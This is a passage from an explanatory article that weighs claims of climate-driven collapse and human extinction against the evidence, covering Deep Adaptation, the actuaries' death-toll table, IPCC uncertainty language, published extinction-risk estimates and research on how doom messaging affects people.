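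Bendell wrote that everything in his paper followed from his summary of the climate science, so Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) began there in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*. They had scientific training, belonged to the same movement as Bendell and also wanted urgent action. They found that he relied mainly on Peter Wadhams's estimate for Arctic sea ice and on methane readings from Arctic News, both of which greatly exaggerate the likely warming. They also objected that he treated "nonlinear" change as unstoppable. A child's height, for example, increases nonlinearly but stops increasing by adulthood.

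Nicholas and colleagues' more important criticism is that Bendell doesn't explain how climate change would make society collapse. He never defines collapse. He tells readers that the power will go off, the taps will run dry and they will fear violent death before they starve, but he doesn't say which failure would cut off the power or why nobody could restore it. Nicholas and colleagues accept that some form of collapse is plausible if governments don't act on a very large scale. They mainly dispute that it is inevitable and near.

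Bendell had already invited criticism from climate scientists, including NASA's Gavin Schmidt, and answered it in *The worst argument to try to win* (Bendell, 2020). According to Nicholas and colleagues, he defended his approach by stressing the importance of real-time measurements. These measurements are useful, but a few years of them can't show that a trend will continue.

In his reply to Nicholas and colleagues, published in openDemocracy's *Criticise Deep Adaptation?*, he alleges 26 misrepresentations. He says that he never claimed the Arctic seabed was already releasing significant amounts of methane, and that he had called ambitious emissions cuts "more critical than ever". His paper did support such cuts. On methane, he had written only that the readings were consistent with a seabed source. That is more careful than the claim he denies making, but it also gives less support to the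 idea that collapse is inevitable.

In notes on their essay, Bendell also rejects the label "doomism". He argues that the end of industrial consumer societies wouldn't be doom for the hundreds of millions of people who suffer under the present system. But many of those people depend on imported grain and factory-made medicines, and would be among the first to die without them.

The revised version, *Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2020), came out two weeks after the critique. Bendell still expected a near-term collapse, but now wrote that the paper did not prove it inevitable, because a proof would have to consider social, economic and political factors. He thereby conceded much of his critics' point about the missing mechanism. An argument based on harvests and fertiliser would have been stronger from the start and would not have needed a methane burst.

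### Breakthrough's scenario for 2050

In 2019 Spratt and Ian Dunlop, a former fossil-fuel executive, wrote one of the most widely reported warnings of collapse. Their scenario for 2050, published by Breakthrough, an Australian think tank, has the world warming by 1.6°C by 2030 and 3°C by 2050. More than half of humanity faces at least 20 days a year of lethal heat, Asia's great rivers nearly dry up, and more than a billion people may have to move. Armed conflict could escalate to nuclear war. They wrote that the most extreme outcomes would be too destructive for them to model, with a "high likelihood of human civilisation coming to an end".

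The website IFLScience shortened this to a high likelihood that civilisation would end within 30 years. Scientists reviewed its article in Science Feedback's *Claim that human civilization could end in 30 years is speculative*, and one of their two complaints was about the headline. Amber Kerr explained that the "high likelihood" applied only if the climate responded far more severely than expected. Richard Betts added that the collapse in the scenario begins around 2050 and takes a long time to unfold.

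They also criticised the scenario itself. Willem Huiskamp asked how anyone could assign a high likelihood to something they couldn't model. He traced the claim to a 2018 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, which gave no peer-reviewed evidence for it. The lethal-heat figure came from research that counted weather as deadly if at least one person had died in it, but Spratt and Dunlop described conditions that humans can't survive. Peter Kalmus was more sympathetic. He thought the heat research was sound and Spratt and Dunlop's basic warning was hard to dismiss, but he saw no support for the claimed likelihood of collapse.

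The scenario's temperatures look less extreme now than in 2019. Long-term warming should be about 1.6°C in 2030, as in the scenario. At the present rate it would reach about 2.3°C in 2050, and reaching the scenario's 3°C by then would require warming twice as fast. But even if the temperatures proved right, Spratt and Dunlop would still need evidence that such warming would end civilisation.

### Would 3°C kill four billion people?

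A more recent claim is that British actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have predicted two billion deaths at 2°C of warming and four billion at 3°C. Roger Hallam has promoted it widely and helped to found a campaign called 4 Billion Dead. It comes from an appendix to *Planetary Solvency*, the 2025 report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. Trust and colleagues propose managing the planet's risks as a regulator manages an insurer's, by deciding which outcomes are intolerable and acting early to avoid them. The appendix sorts outcomes by severity:

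| Rating | Deaths | Loss of GDP | Warming by 2050 | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | over 4 billion | 50% or more | 3°C or more | states fragment or fail worldwide |
| Catastrophic | over 2 billion | 25% or more | 2°C or more | severe fragmentation in many regions |
| Decimation | over 800 million | 10% or more | limited to 2°C | vulnerable states fail |
| Severe | over 400 million | 5% or more | limited to 1.5°C after overshoot | some fragmentation in the most vulnerable states |
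| Limited | over 80 million | 1% or more | below 1.5°C | many costly disasters |

In a clarification on the web page for *Planetary Solvency*, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries says that entries in the table should be compared only within a column. The top row therefore doesn't mean that 3°C of warming would kill four billion people. The institute compares the table to a hospital scale on which a high fever and a failing organ both count as critical, though one needn't cause the other. The original report supports this reading. Trust and colleagues rated the world as "severe" for climate in 2025 but only "limited" for deaths, and they didn't forecast mortality because there was too little research to base a forecast on.

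The layout still made the mistake easy, and newspapers made it immediately. David Armstrong McKay spoke to one of the report's writers for a fact-check on climatetippingpoints.info. The writer agreed that the death figures weren't based on any specific analysis and described them as a hypothetical worst case. This differs slightly from the institute's explanation, because a worst case for 3°C does connect the deaths to the temperature. Either way, the figures aren't predictions. The claim has nevertheless been influential. Hallam reports that a court trying climate activists accepted four billion deaths at 3°C as an agreed fact.

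Spratt, who does not tend to play down climate risks, also investigated the numbers. A colleague told him that they came from "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper on catastrophic warming, but its lead author, Luke Kemp, said that the paper contains no mortality forecasts. Spratt suspects that someone applied the percentages for GDP to the world's population. The GDP and mortality percentages match in every row, though that would also be natural in a scale of severity.

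He also checked whether the figures were plausible. If two billion people died by 2040, when he expects warming to reach 2°C, that would mean more than 130 million extra deaths a year, compared with about 62 million deaths a year now from all causes. He finds billions of deaths at 3°C more believable if they occur over many centuries, as the sea rises and farmland disappears. He cites Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt, who estimated that 2°C of warming would cause 300 million to 3 billion deaths over the next century or so. They assumed one early death for every 1,000 tonnes of fossil carbon burned, a rule of thumb that may not hold in a much hotter world.

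The economic forecast has slightly more support. Trust and colleagues expect warming to cut world GDP by 50% between 2070 and 2090 unless policy changes. They used a reverse stress test, in which an analyst assumes a temperature at which the economy would be worth nothing, then draws a curve from today's losses to that point. Spratt notes that other assumptions about that point give losses of 30% or 80%. He also checked a claim, made in the 2023 study behind the 50% figure, that most assets would be uninsurable at 4°C. The claim's only footnote led to remarks by an insurance executive about basement shops in New York and Mumbai.

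The actuaries' criticism of lower damage estimates is better supported. One well-known model puts the loss from 3°C of warming at 2% of GDP, but it assumes that 87% of the economy would hardly be affected. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, the 2023 study, lists a British investor whose published figures show warming of at least 3°C reducing its returns by 0.1% a year, half as much as an orderly switch to clean energy would. Published estimates of the loss at 3°C range from 2% to 63% of GDP. Past disasters can't show which estimate is right, because they happened in a cooler world.

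Even a large loss of GDP need not mean collapse, because economists usually measure the loss against a future without climate change. An economy growing by 2% a year would be about 3.6 times its present size in 2090, and a 50% loss would leave it 1.8 times as large as now. Halving today's economy would be far worse, and people who cite the 50% figure don't always say which they mean.

The team's actual forecast for society is less dramatic than the four billion figure. Global Tipping Points' *Planetary Solvency Dashboard* gives a 40 to 90% chance of "severe" to "decimation" level effects by 2050, which means vulnerable states may fail and many people may die. Worldwide fragmentation is two categories higher. These are expert judgements, not based on a model of society. The dashboard also includes a 19% loss of GDP by 2050 from a study that *Nature* retracted in December 2025 because of data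 errors. The researchers' corrected estimate is about 17%.

### What earlier collapses can tell us

Drought has accompanied the fall of several ancient societies. The Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia broke up during a dry period around 2200 BC, and the cities of the Indus valley emptied between about 1900 and 1700 BC as the monsoon weakened. In the Maya lowlands, lake sediments suggest that rainfall fell by about half during the worst droughts of the 9th and 10th centuries. People abandoned most of the large southern cities over more than a hundred years.

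These cases show that a change in climate can help bring down a complex society, but rarely that climate did it alone. An Alaskan volcano erupted in 43 BC, for example, and the cooling probably contributed to famine in Egypt. Rome annexed the country 13 years later, but only after Cleopatra had lost a war. Dagomar Degroot and colleagues warned in 2021 that researchers tend to look for disasters in periods of bad climate and overlook the communities that coped.

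When ancient states collapsed, their people usually survived. Indus families moved to smaller settlements, the Maya city of Chichén Itzá grew while Maya cities further south emptied, and millions of Maya live in the region today. Institutions can also survive enormous death tolls. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europeans in about five years, but the main kingdoms survived.

Past collapses are not a reliable guide to what would happen to a global economy. Modern trade protects people from local droughts that would once have killed them, because they can buy grain from other continents, which Akkadian farmers couldn't do. But most Akkadians could grow their own food if the government fell, whereas more than half of humanity now lives in towns and depends on electricity and deliveries. The global climate also changed far less in those centuries than it would with 3°C of warming.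 No worldwide civilisation has ever collapsed, so there is no precedent for how one would fail or how long recovery would take.

### Would a collapse lead to extinction?

If a collapse killed 99.99% of people, about 820,000 would remain. To survive over generations, they would need water, food they could gather or grow, a bearable climate and enough partners to avoid inbreeding. They wouldn't need cities or farms. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age, and a few thousand hunter-gatherers lived there for at least 8,000 years without outside contact.

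The first years would be hardest for people used to shops and hospitals, but a smaller population would inherit large supplies. The world's grain stocks contain enough calories to feed 100 million people for more than 30 years, though much would spoil or be out of reach. Survivors would also have seeds, livestock, tools and books. In the worst places, violence and disease could still kill nearly everyone.

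Collapse would also limit the warming, because factories and power stations would stop emitting carbon dioxide. If industry ended in 2050, with the world about 2.3°C warmer, losing the cooling effect of its aerosol pollution could eventually warm the world by up to about 0.85°C more. Lower methane emissions would offset part of that, while thawing permafrost would add a little. Survivors would therefore probably face around 3°C of warming, which would leave many places habitable.

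Nuclear war is the most serious way a collapse could become something worse. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight and could ruin harvests for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Even in their worst case some people survive, especially in Australia and New Zealand, but survivors elsewhere would lose much of the food and outside help they would need. Nicholas and colleagues usefully point out that if people fear climate change because it could lead to nuclear war, they should say so, because disarmament would then also reduce the danger.

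Whether survivors could rebuild an industrial civilisation is much less certain than whether they could stay alive. In their favour, people invented farming independently in at least six parts of the world, and survivors would already have crops, refined metal from ruined cities, and the knowledge that machines and vaccines are possible. However, all those inventions of farming came after the climate settled into an unusually stable period about 11,700 years ago. Survivors would have to farm in a less stable climate, and much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for many centuries.

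Survivors would also have less oil and gas within easy reach than the first industrial societies had. Some writers think this could prevent a second industrial revolution. But large amounts of coal remain near the surface, and people could build dams and burn charcoal, so the shortage might slow recovery without stopping it.

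## How likely the worst outcomes are, and how uncertain the estimates

Published estimates of the chance that climate change will cause human extinction range from less than one in a million to a few in a hundred. They cover different periods and different kinds of catastrophe, and all depend heavily on judgement, because nobody has a tested way to calculate the chance of something that has never happened. Scientists can estimate the probability of future temperatures much more reliably, especially over the next few years.

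### How climate scientists give dates and odds

A temperature projection has three main sources of uncertainty. Nobody knows how much greenhouse gas people will emit, exactly how strongly the climate will respond, or when natural swings such as El Niño will make a year unusually hot or cool. The IPCC deals with emissions by describing several scenarios. For each one, it combines climate models with other evidence to give a range for the response, and it averages over 20 years to smooth out most of the natural swings. Its 2021 report gives these best estimates of warming above 1850–1900, with ranges that have about a 90% chance of containing the true value:

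| Emissions | 2021–2040 | 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.5°C (1.2–1.7) | 1.4°C (1.0–1.8) |
| Intermediate | 1.5°C (1.2–1.8) | 2.7°C (2.1–3.5) |
| Very high | 1.6°C (1.3–1.9) | 4.4°C (3.3–5.7) |

The first period is centred on 2030, and its projected warming differs little between scenarios. Even with very high emissions, the top of the range is 1.9°C. By the end of the century, warming depends heavily on emissions. The IPCC doesn't say how probable each scenario is, so its estimate of 4.4°C under very high emissions is a forecast only for someone who expects those emissions.

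Where the evidence allows it, the IPCC expresses the chance of an outcome in ten fixed terms:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

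A separate five-level scale, from very low to very high, rates confidence by how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, quote a finding that uses both scales, from the IPCC's previous major report. The IPCC thought it very unlikely that climate sensitivity was above 6°C, but had only medium confidence in that judgement.

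The IPCC also describes outcomes that it calls "low-likelihood, high-impact". For example, with very high emissions, it considers a sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 likely, but it can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because ice sheets might break up in ways that scientists don't understand well. The higher figure has no firm probability, so a journalist who writes that the IPCC expects 2 metres has misread it. An engineer choosing a site for a nuclear plant should still plan for 2 metres, because the consequences of a mistake would be so serious.

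Carana's sum for 2026 added up several outcomes that "could" happen, so the total is much less likely than any one of them. If five independent outcomes each have a 10% chance, the chance of all five happening is 1 in 100,000. Real climate outcomes often share a cause, such as high climate sensitivity, so the true probability would be higher than that, but still far below 10%.

### Does the IPCC understate the danger?

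The best way to check whether scientists overstate or understate climate change is to compare their old projections with what happened. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues collected such comparisons in *Climate change prediction* (2013) and found that scientists had more often projected too little change than too much. The IPCC's 2001 report, for example, projected less than 2 millimetres of sea-level rise a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC's projections also left out permafrost carbon. The main exception was its first report, in 1990, which projected too much warming.

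The record since then is more mixed:

| | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 1993–2006 | under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year: faster |
| Arctic summer ice up to 2012 | a slower decline in most models | record lows in 2007 and 2012: faster |
| Arctic summer ice, 2005–2024 | continued decline in most models | no statistically significant decline: slower |
| Warming in the 30 years after 1990 | about 0.3°C per decade | about 0.2°C per decade: slower |
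| First month above 2°C | midpoint of 2034 in 45 models | November 2026 in the ERA5 dataset: earlier |

Brysse and colleagues call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists ask for more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones because scientists value restraint. Scientists may also fear that opponents will accuse them of exaggerating.

NASA's Gavin Schmidt doubted this in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), pointing out that some scientists had been quite happy to make dramatic forecasts, including the failed ones for Arctic sea ice. He said that he and others had criticised those forecasts because they had no physical basis, not because they feared drama. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied below the article that such forecasters are exceptions. He thinks that people who grew up in a stable world find it hard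 to imagine a very different one, and that colleagues may ridicule a scientist who makes a bold claim. A report that many people have to agree on also tends towards what the most cautious of them will accept.

Rahmstorf's last point fits the sea-level record well. Part of the error arose because models handled ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica badly. As with permafrost carbon, leaving out an effect because nobody can calculate it well amounts to assuming it is zero.

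Herrando-Pérez and colleagues examined the IPCC's wording rather than its accuracy, counting 3,191 terms of confidence and likelihood in the physical-science part of its previous major report. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were only "likely" or "unlikely". The most certain terms made up no more than 8% in any part of the report. They call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that people are warming the planet.

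The count can't show that the danger is greater than the IPCC thinks, because a cautious statement may be correct and some of the caution applies to reassuring findings. In the climate sensitivity example, higher confidence would have made the finding less alarming. In its press release, *IPCC undersells climate 'emergency'* (2019), Flinders University nevertheless concluded from the study that the threats are "much greater" than the IPCC's reports suggest.

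Even if scientists' estimates were heavily biased towards caution, extinction by 2030 wouldn't be plausible. At the present rate, long-term warming will increase by about 0.14°C by the end of that year. Sea-level rise was later measured at about 80% above the IPCC's projections, and if warming were underestimated by as much, the increase would be 0.25°C. If the true rate were ten times the estimate, the increase would be 1.4°C, which would be terrifying but would still leave most of the world's land habitable. Much of the evidence against abrupt warming also comes from thermometers, satellites and air samples, whose readings aren't affected by cautious wording.

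### The case for studying the worst outcomes

A more persuasive criticism is that scientists spend too little time studying the worst outcomes. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that research has concentrated on 1.5 and 2°C of warming, partly because those are the Paris Agreement's targets. They cite a study that found IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C and above less often than its likelihood justifies. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% discussed extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict.

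"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, defines a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a quarter of the world's population, with severe disruption to systems such as the food supply, within years or decades. According to the paper, climate change could contribute to one by setting off a war, helping a disease to spread, or causing many smaller failures that add up. It could also leave societies too weak to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war. The paper calls this a latent risk because nobody would notice it in normal times.

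Knowing about the worst cases can change decisions. The minimax method compares policies by their worst possible outcomes. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, for example, might make the most likely future better but the worst one worse, because the world would warm quickly if the spraying suddenly stopped. Kemp and colleagues also point out that research on nuclear winter in the 1980s strengthened public support for disarmament. They call for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, but they don't estimate the probability of extinction.

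Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied the same year that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They argued that researchers already overuse scenarios with very high emissions, which now look implausible. Both sides are partly right, because many papers use an extreme scenario but most of those calculate only a single effect, such as the loss of one crop. Few examine how failed harvests, debt and war might combine. Governments have begun to take an interest in these questions. RAND (2024) assessed catastrophic risks over the next 30 years for the US Department of Homeland Security and included rapid and severe climate change among them.

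### Thick tails

The economist Martin Weitzman made a mathematical argument for paying attention to extremes in 2009. The tail of a probability curve shows how likely extreme values are, and in a thick tail the probability falls slowly. The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity leaves about a 5% chance that it is above 5°C. Three curves that agree on this can give very different odds for higher values:

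| Type of curve | Above 5°C | Above 8°C | Above 10°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (thin tail) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 230 million |
| Lognormal (thicker) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Power law (thick tail) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 160 |

These curves are hard to tell apart using evidence, because they differ most where there are hardly any data. Weitzman showed that when people judge a risk from limited data, the tail can remain thick even after they have used everything they know.

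A thick tail matters because harm probably grows faster than warming. On the power-law curve in the table, doubling the value divides the chance of exceeding it by eight. If doubling the warming makes the harm more than eight times as bad, the rarest cases dominate the average harm, which then has no upper limit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works in that case, and society should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid the extremes.

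William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that this result holds only under special conditions, including a way of valuing losses that puts no limit on how bad they can be. Robert Pindyck showed in the same year that once there is a limit, a thick tail doesn't always justify more spending than a thin one. Gerard Roe and Yoram Bauman objected on physical grounds in 2013 that if climate sensitivity is very high, the ocean takes so long to warm that the most extreme temperatures arrive only after many centuries.

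The tail has also become thinner as evidence has improved. In 2013 the IPCC put the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C at up to 10%. By 2021 it put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at only about 5%. Kemp and colleagues give an 18% chance that sensitivity is above 4.5°C, but this is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. That range covers about two-thirds of the probability, and if the remaining third is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of exceeding even 4°C is about 17%. Still, a few percent is a high chance of something so dangerous, and these objections don't undermine Weitzman's basic advice to insure against it.

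### What the extinction estimates measure

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in 1,000. His definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. The only direct causes he knows of are extreme greenhouse effects that would boil or dry up the oceans, and he considers these very unlikely. Much of his estimate allows for causes nobody has thought of.

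For a 2022 report, John Halstead, who studies climate risk, tried several ways of calculating the chance that climate change would directly cause human extinction. He struggled to get it above one in 100,000, however long the period. The careers charity 80,000 Hours guesses that the direct risk is below one in a million. It puts the risk that climate change adds through other dangers, such as war, at about one in 10,000.

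Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) reports the views of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. They estimated the chance that humans will go extinct with climate change as a *necessary* cause, even if something else is the direct cause. For example, extinction from a nuclear war would count if the war would not have happened without a climate-related famine.

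The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, is the largest of these exercises, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Its main questions about extinction covered nuclear weapons, disease and artificial intelligence, with no separate estimate for climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for 2100, and a later summary by Hadshar adds those for 2030.

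| Source | What the estimate covers | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | existential catastrophe from climate change | 2120 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead | extinction directly from climate change | any time | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | extinction directly from climate change | no date given | below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | climate change's contribution through other dangers | no date given | about 1 in 10,000 |
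| Good Judgment | extinction with climate change as a necessary cause | 2100 | 1 in 100 |
| Good Judgment | the same | 2300 | 3 in 100 |
| Hadshar, superforecasters | extinction from all causes | 2030 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | extinction from all causes | 2100 | 1 in 100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | extinction from all causes | 2100 | 6 in 100 |

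The tournament also counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. The superforecasters' one-in-10,000 estimate for 2030 includes every danger they could think of, which implies that the risk from climate change alone is no higher than that.

Good Judgment's 1% looks alarming beside the other climate estimates, but a few forecasters had a large effect on it. Nearly all of them gave a figure between 0 and 1%, and the median within that group was about one in 180,000. One person said 10%. The effect is even clearer for 2300. Of 26 forecasters, 21 gave at most 1%, with a median of 0.05%. Four gave 2 to 5%, and one gave 55%. If each person in the large group had given the median and the four had averaged 3.5%, the simple average would be:

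$$\frac{21 \times 0.05 + 4 \times 3.5 + 55}{26} \approx 2.7\%$$

That is close to the published 3%. Without the one forecast of 55%, the average would be 0.6%.

Another forecaster showed how to build up an estimate from other dangers. For each danger, they multiplied a rough chance of extinction by the share of cases in which climate change would be a necessary cause. In order, the terms below are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, natural disasters and unknown causes:

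$$\frac{0.1}{1000} + \frac{0.1}{1000} + \frac{0.01}{100} + \frac{0.1}{1000} + \frac{0.3}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.05}{1000} \approx \frac{1}{2000}$$

The method is sensible because it makes each assumption visible, but the inputs are guesses. Some of the forecasters' other reasons were weaker. One worried that methane from the seabed could cause a runaway greenhouse effect, but methane could not supply nearly enough heating for that. Another expected humans to be living on several planets by 2100.

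People also find it very hard to express tiny probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in 1,000, instead of percentages. The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody knows by how much. The choice of experts may also affect the estimates. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a particular interest in extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

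A good forecasting record is only limited help in judging the risk of extinction. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. That doesn't show which group is better at judging extinction in 2100. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, collects expert judgements of extinction risk where they exist, but there has never been a comparable event to test them against.

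The estimates are therefore most useful for rough comparisons. Nearly everyone who made one thinks climate change is much more likely to contribute to extinction through war or another disaster than to cause it directly. They agree less about catastrophes that leave survivors. 80,000 Hours thinks it extremely unlikely that climate change will cause more than a billion early deaths, even in the worst 1% of cases, while some superforecasters thought billions of deaths were possible.

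### What a missed deadline shows

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of a climate apocalypse made since 1970 and reported in 2021 that 48 of the dates had already passed. A failed prediction is evidence mainly against the reasoning behind it, although people often use such lists to dismiss all warnings about the climate.

Suppose that in 2012 someone gave equal odds to two views of the Arctic. On the fast view, there was a 90% chance of an ice-free summer by 2019. On the slow view, which expected one around 2050, the chance by 2019 was only 1%. When 2019 passed and the ice was still there, the probability of the fast view should have fallen from 50% to about 9%:

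$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 0.09$$

The probability of the slow view rises to 91%, because the ice was likely to survive that long if that view was right. Similarly, humanity's survival past 2026 will be strong evidence against Carana's sum and McPherson's judgement. It will provide almost no evidence about whether permafrost will add a few tenths of a degree by 2100 or whether harvests could fail in several countries at once.

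Nobody would be left to see an extinction prediction come true, so people would find only failed predictions however dangerous the world was. The fact that humans are still here is therefore weaker evidence against these predictions than it seems. The better evidence is that the methane burst and the many degrees of warming that were supposed to come first haven't happened. A forecaster who responds by moving the date needs to explain what was wrong with the old calculation and why the new one is better.

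Ordinary climate projections have a much better record. Hausfather and colleagues tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the later warming, and 14 did after the researchers accounted for differences between expected and actual emissions.

### What messages of doom do to people

In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey can't show where they got this belief, and many may not have meant extinction. But it shows that fear about climate change is common well beyond the small audience for McPherson's predictions.

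Experiments give mixed results on whether fear makes people act. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, mostly from health research, and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour as intended, and worked better when they included advice on what to do. In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that dire messages about the climate could make people who strongly believed that the world is fair more sceptical of global warming. Messages that included possible solutions didn't have this effect.

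The largest test, reported by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, covered more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's sharing of climate information on social media more than any of the ten alternatives did. But they reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that would get real trees planted, and none of the other messages increased it. Fear may therefore help a message spread without making people work harder on the problem.

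Global Policy's *What is the Harm in Forecasting Catastrophe due to Man-Made Global Warming?* calls on learned societies to hold the wildest exaggerators to account. Schmidt doubts that scientists can predict the effects of their words, and thinks they should mostly try to tell the truth as they see it. Kemp and colleagues consider the evidence on messages of fear and hope mixed, and recommend fitting the message to the audience.

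Most of these experiments used frightening messages about harm that people could still reduce, whereas McPherson calls emissions cuts futile. Their results can't show how people respond to his message, though they give little reason to expect that it will lead people to do more to cut emissions.
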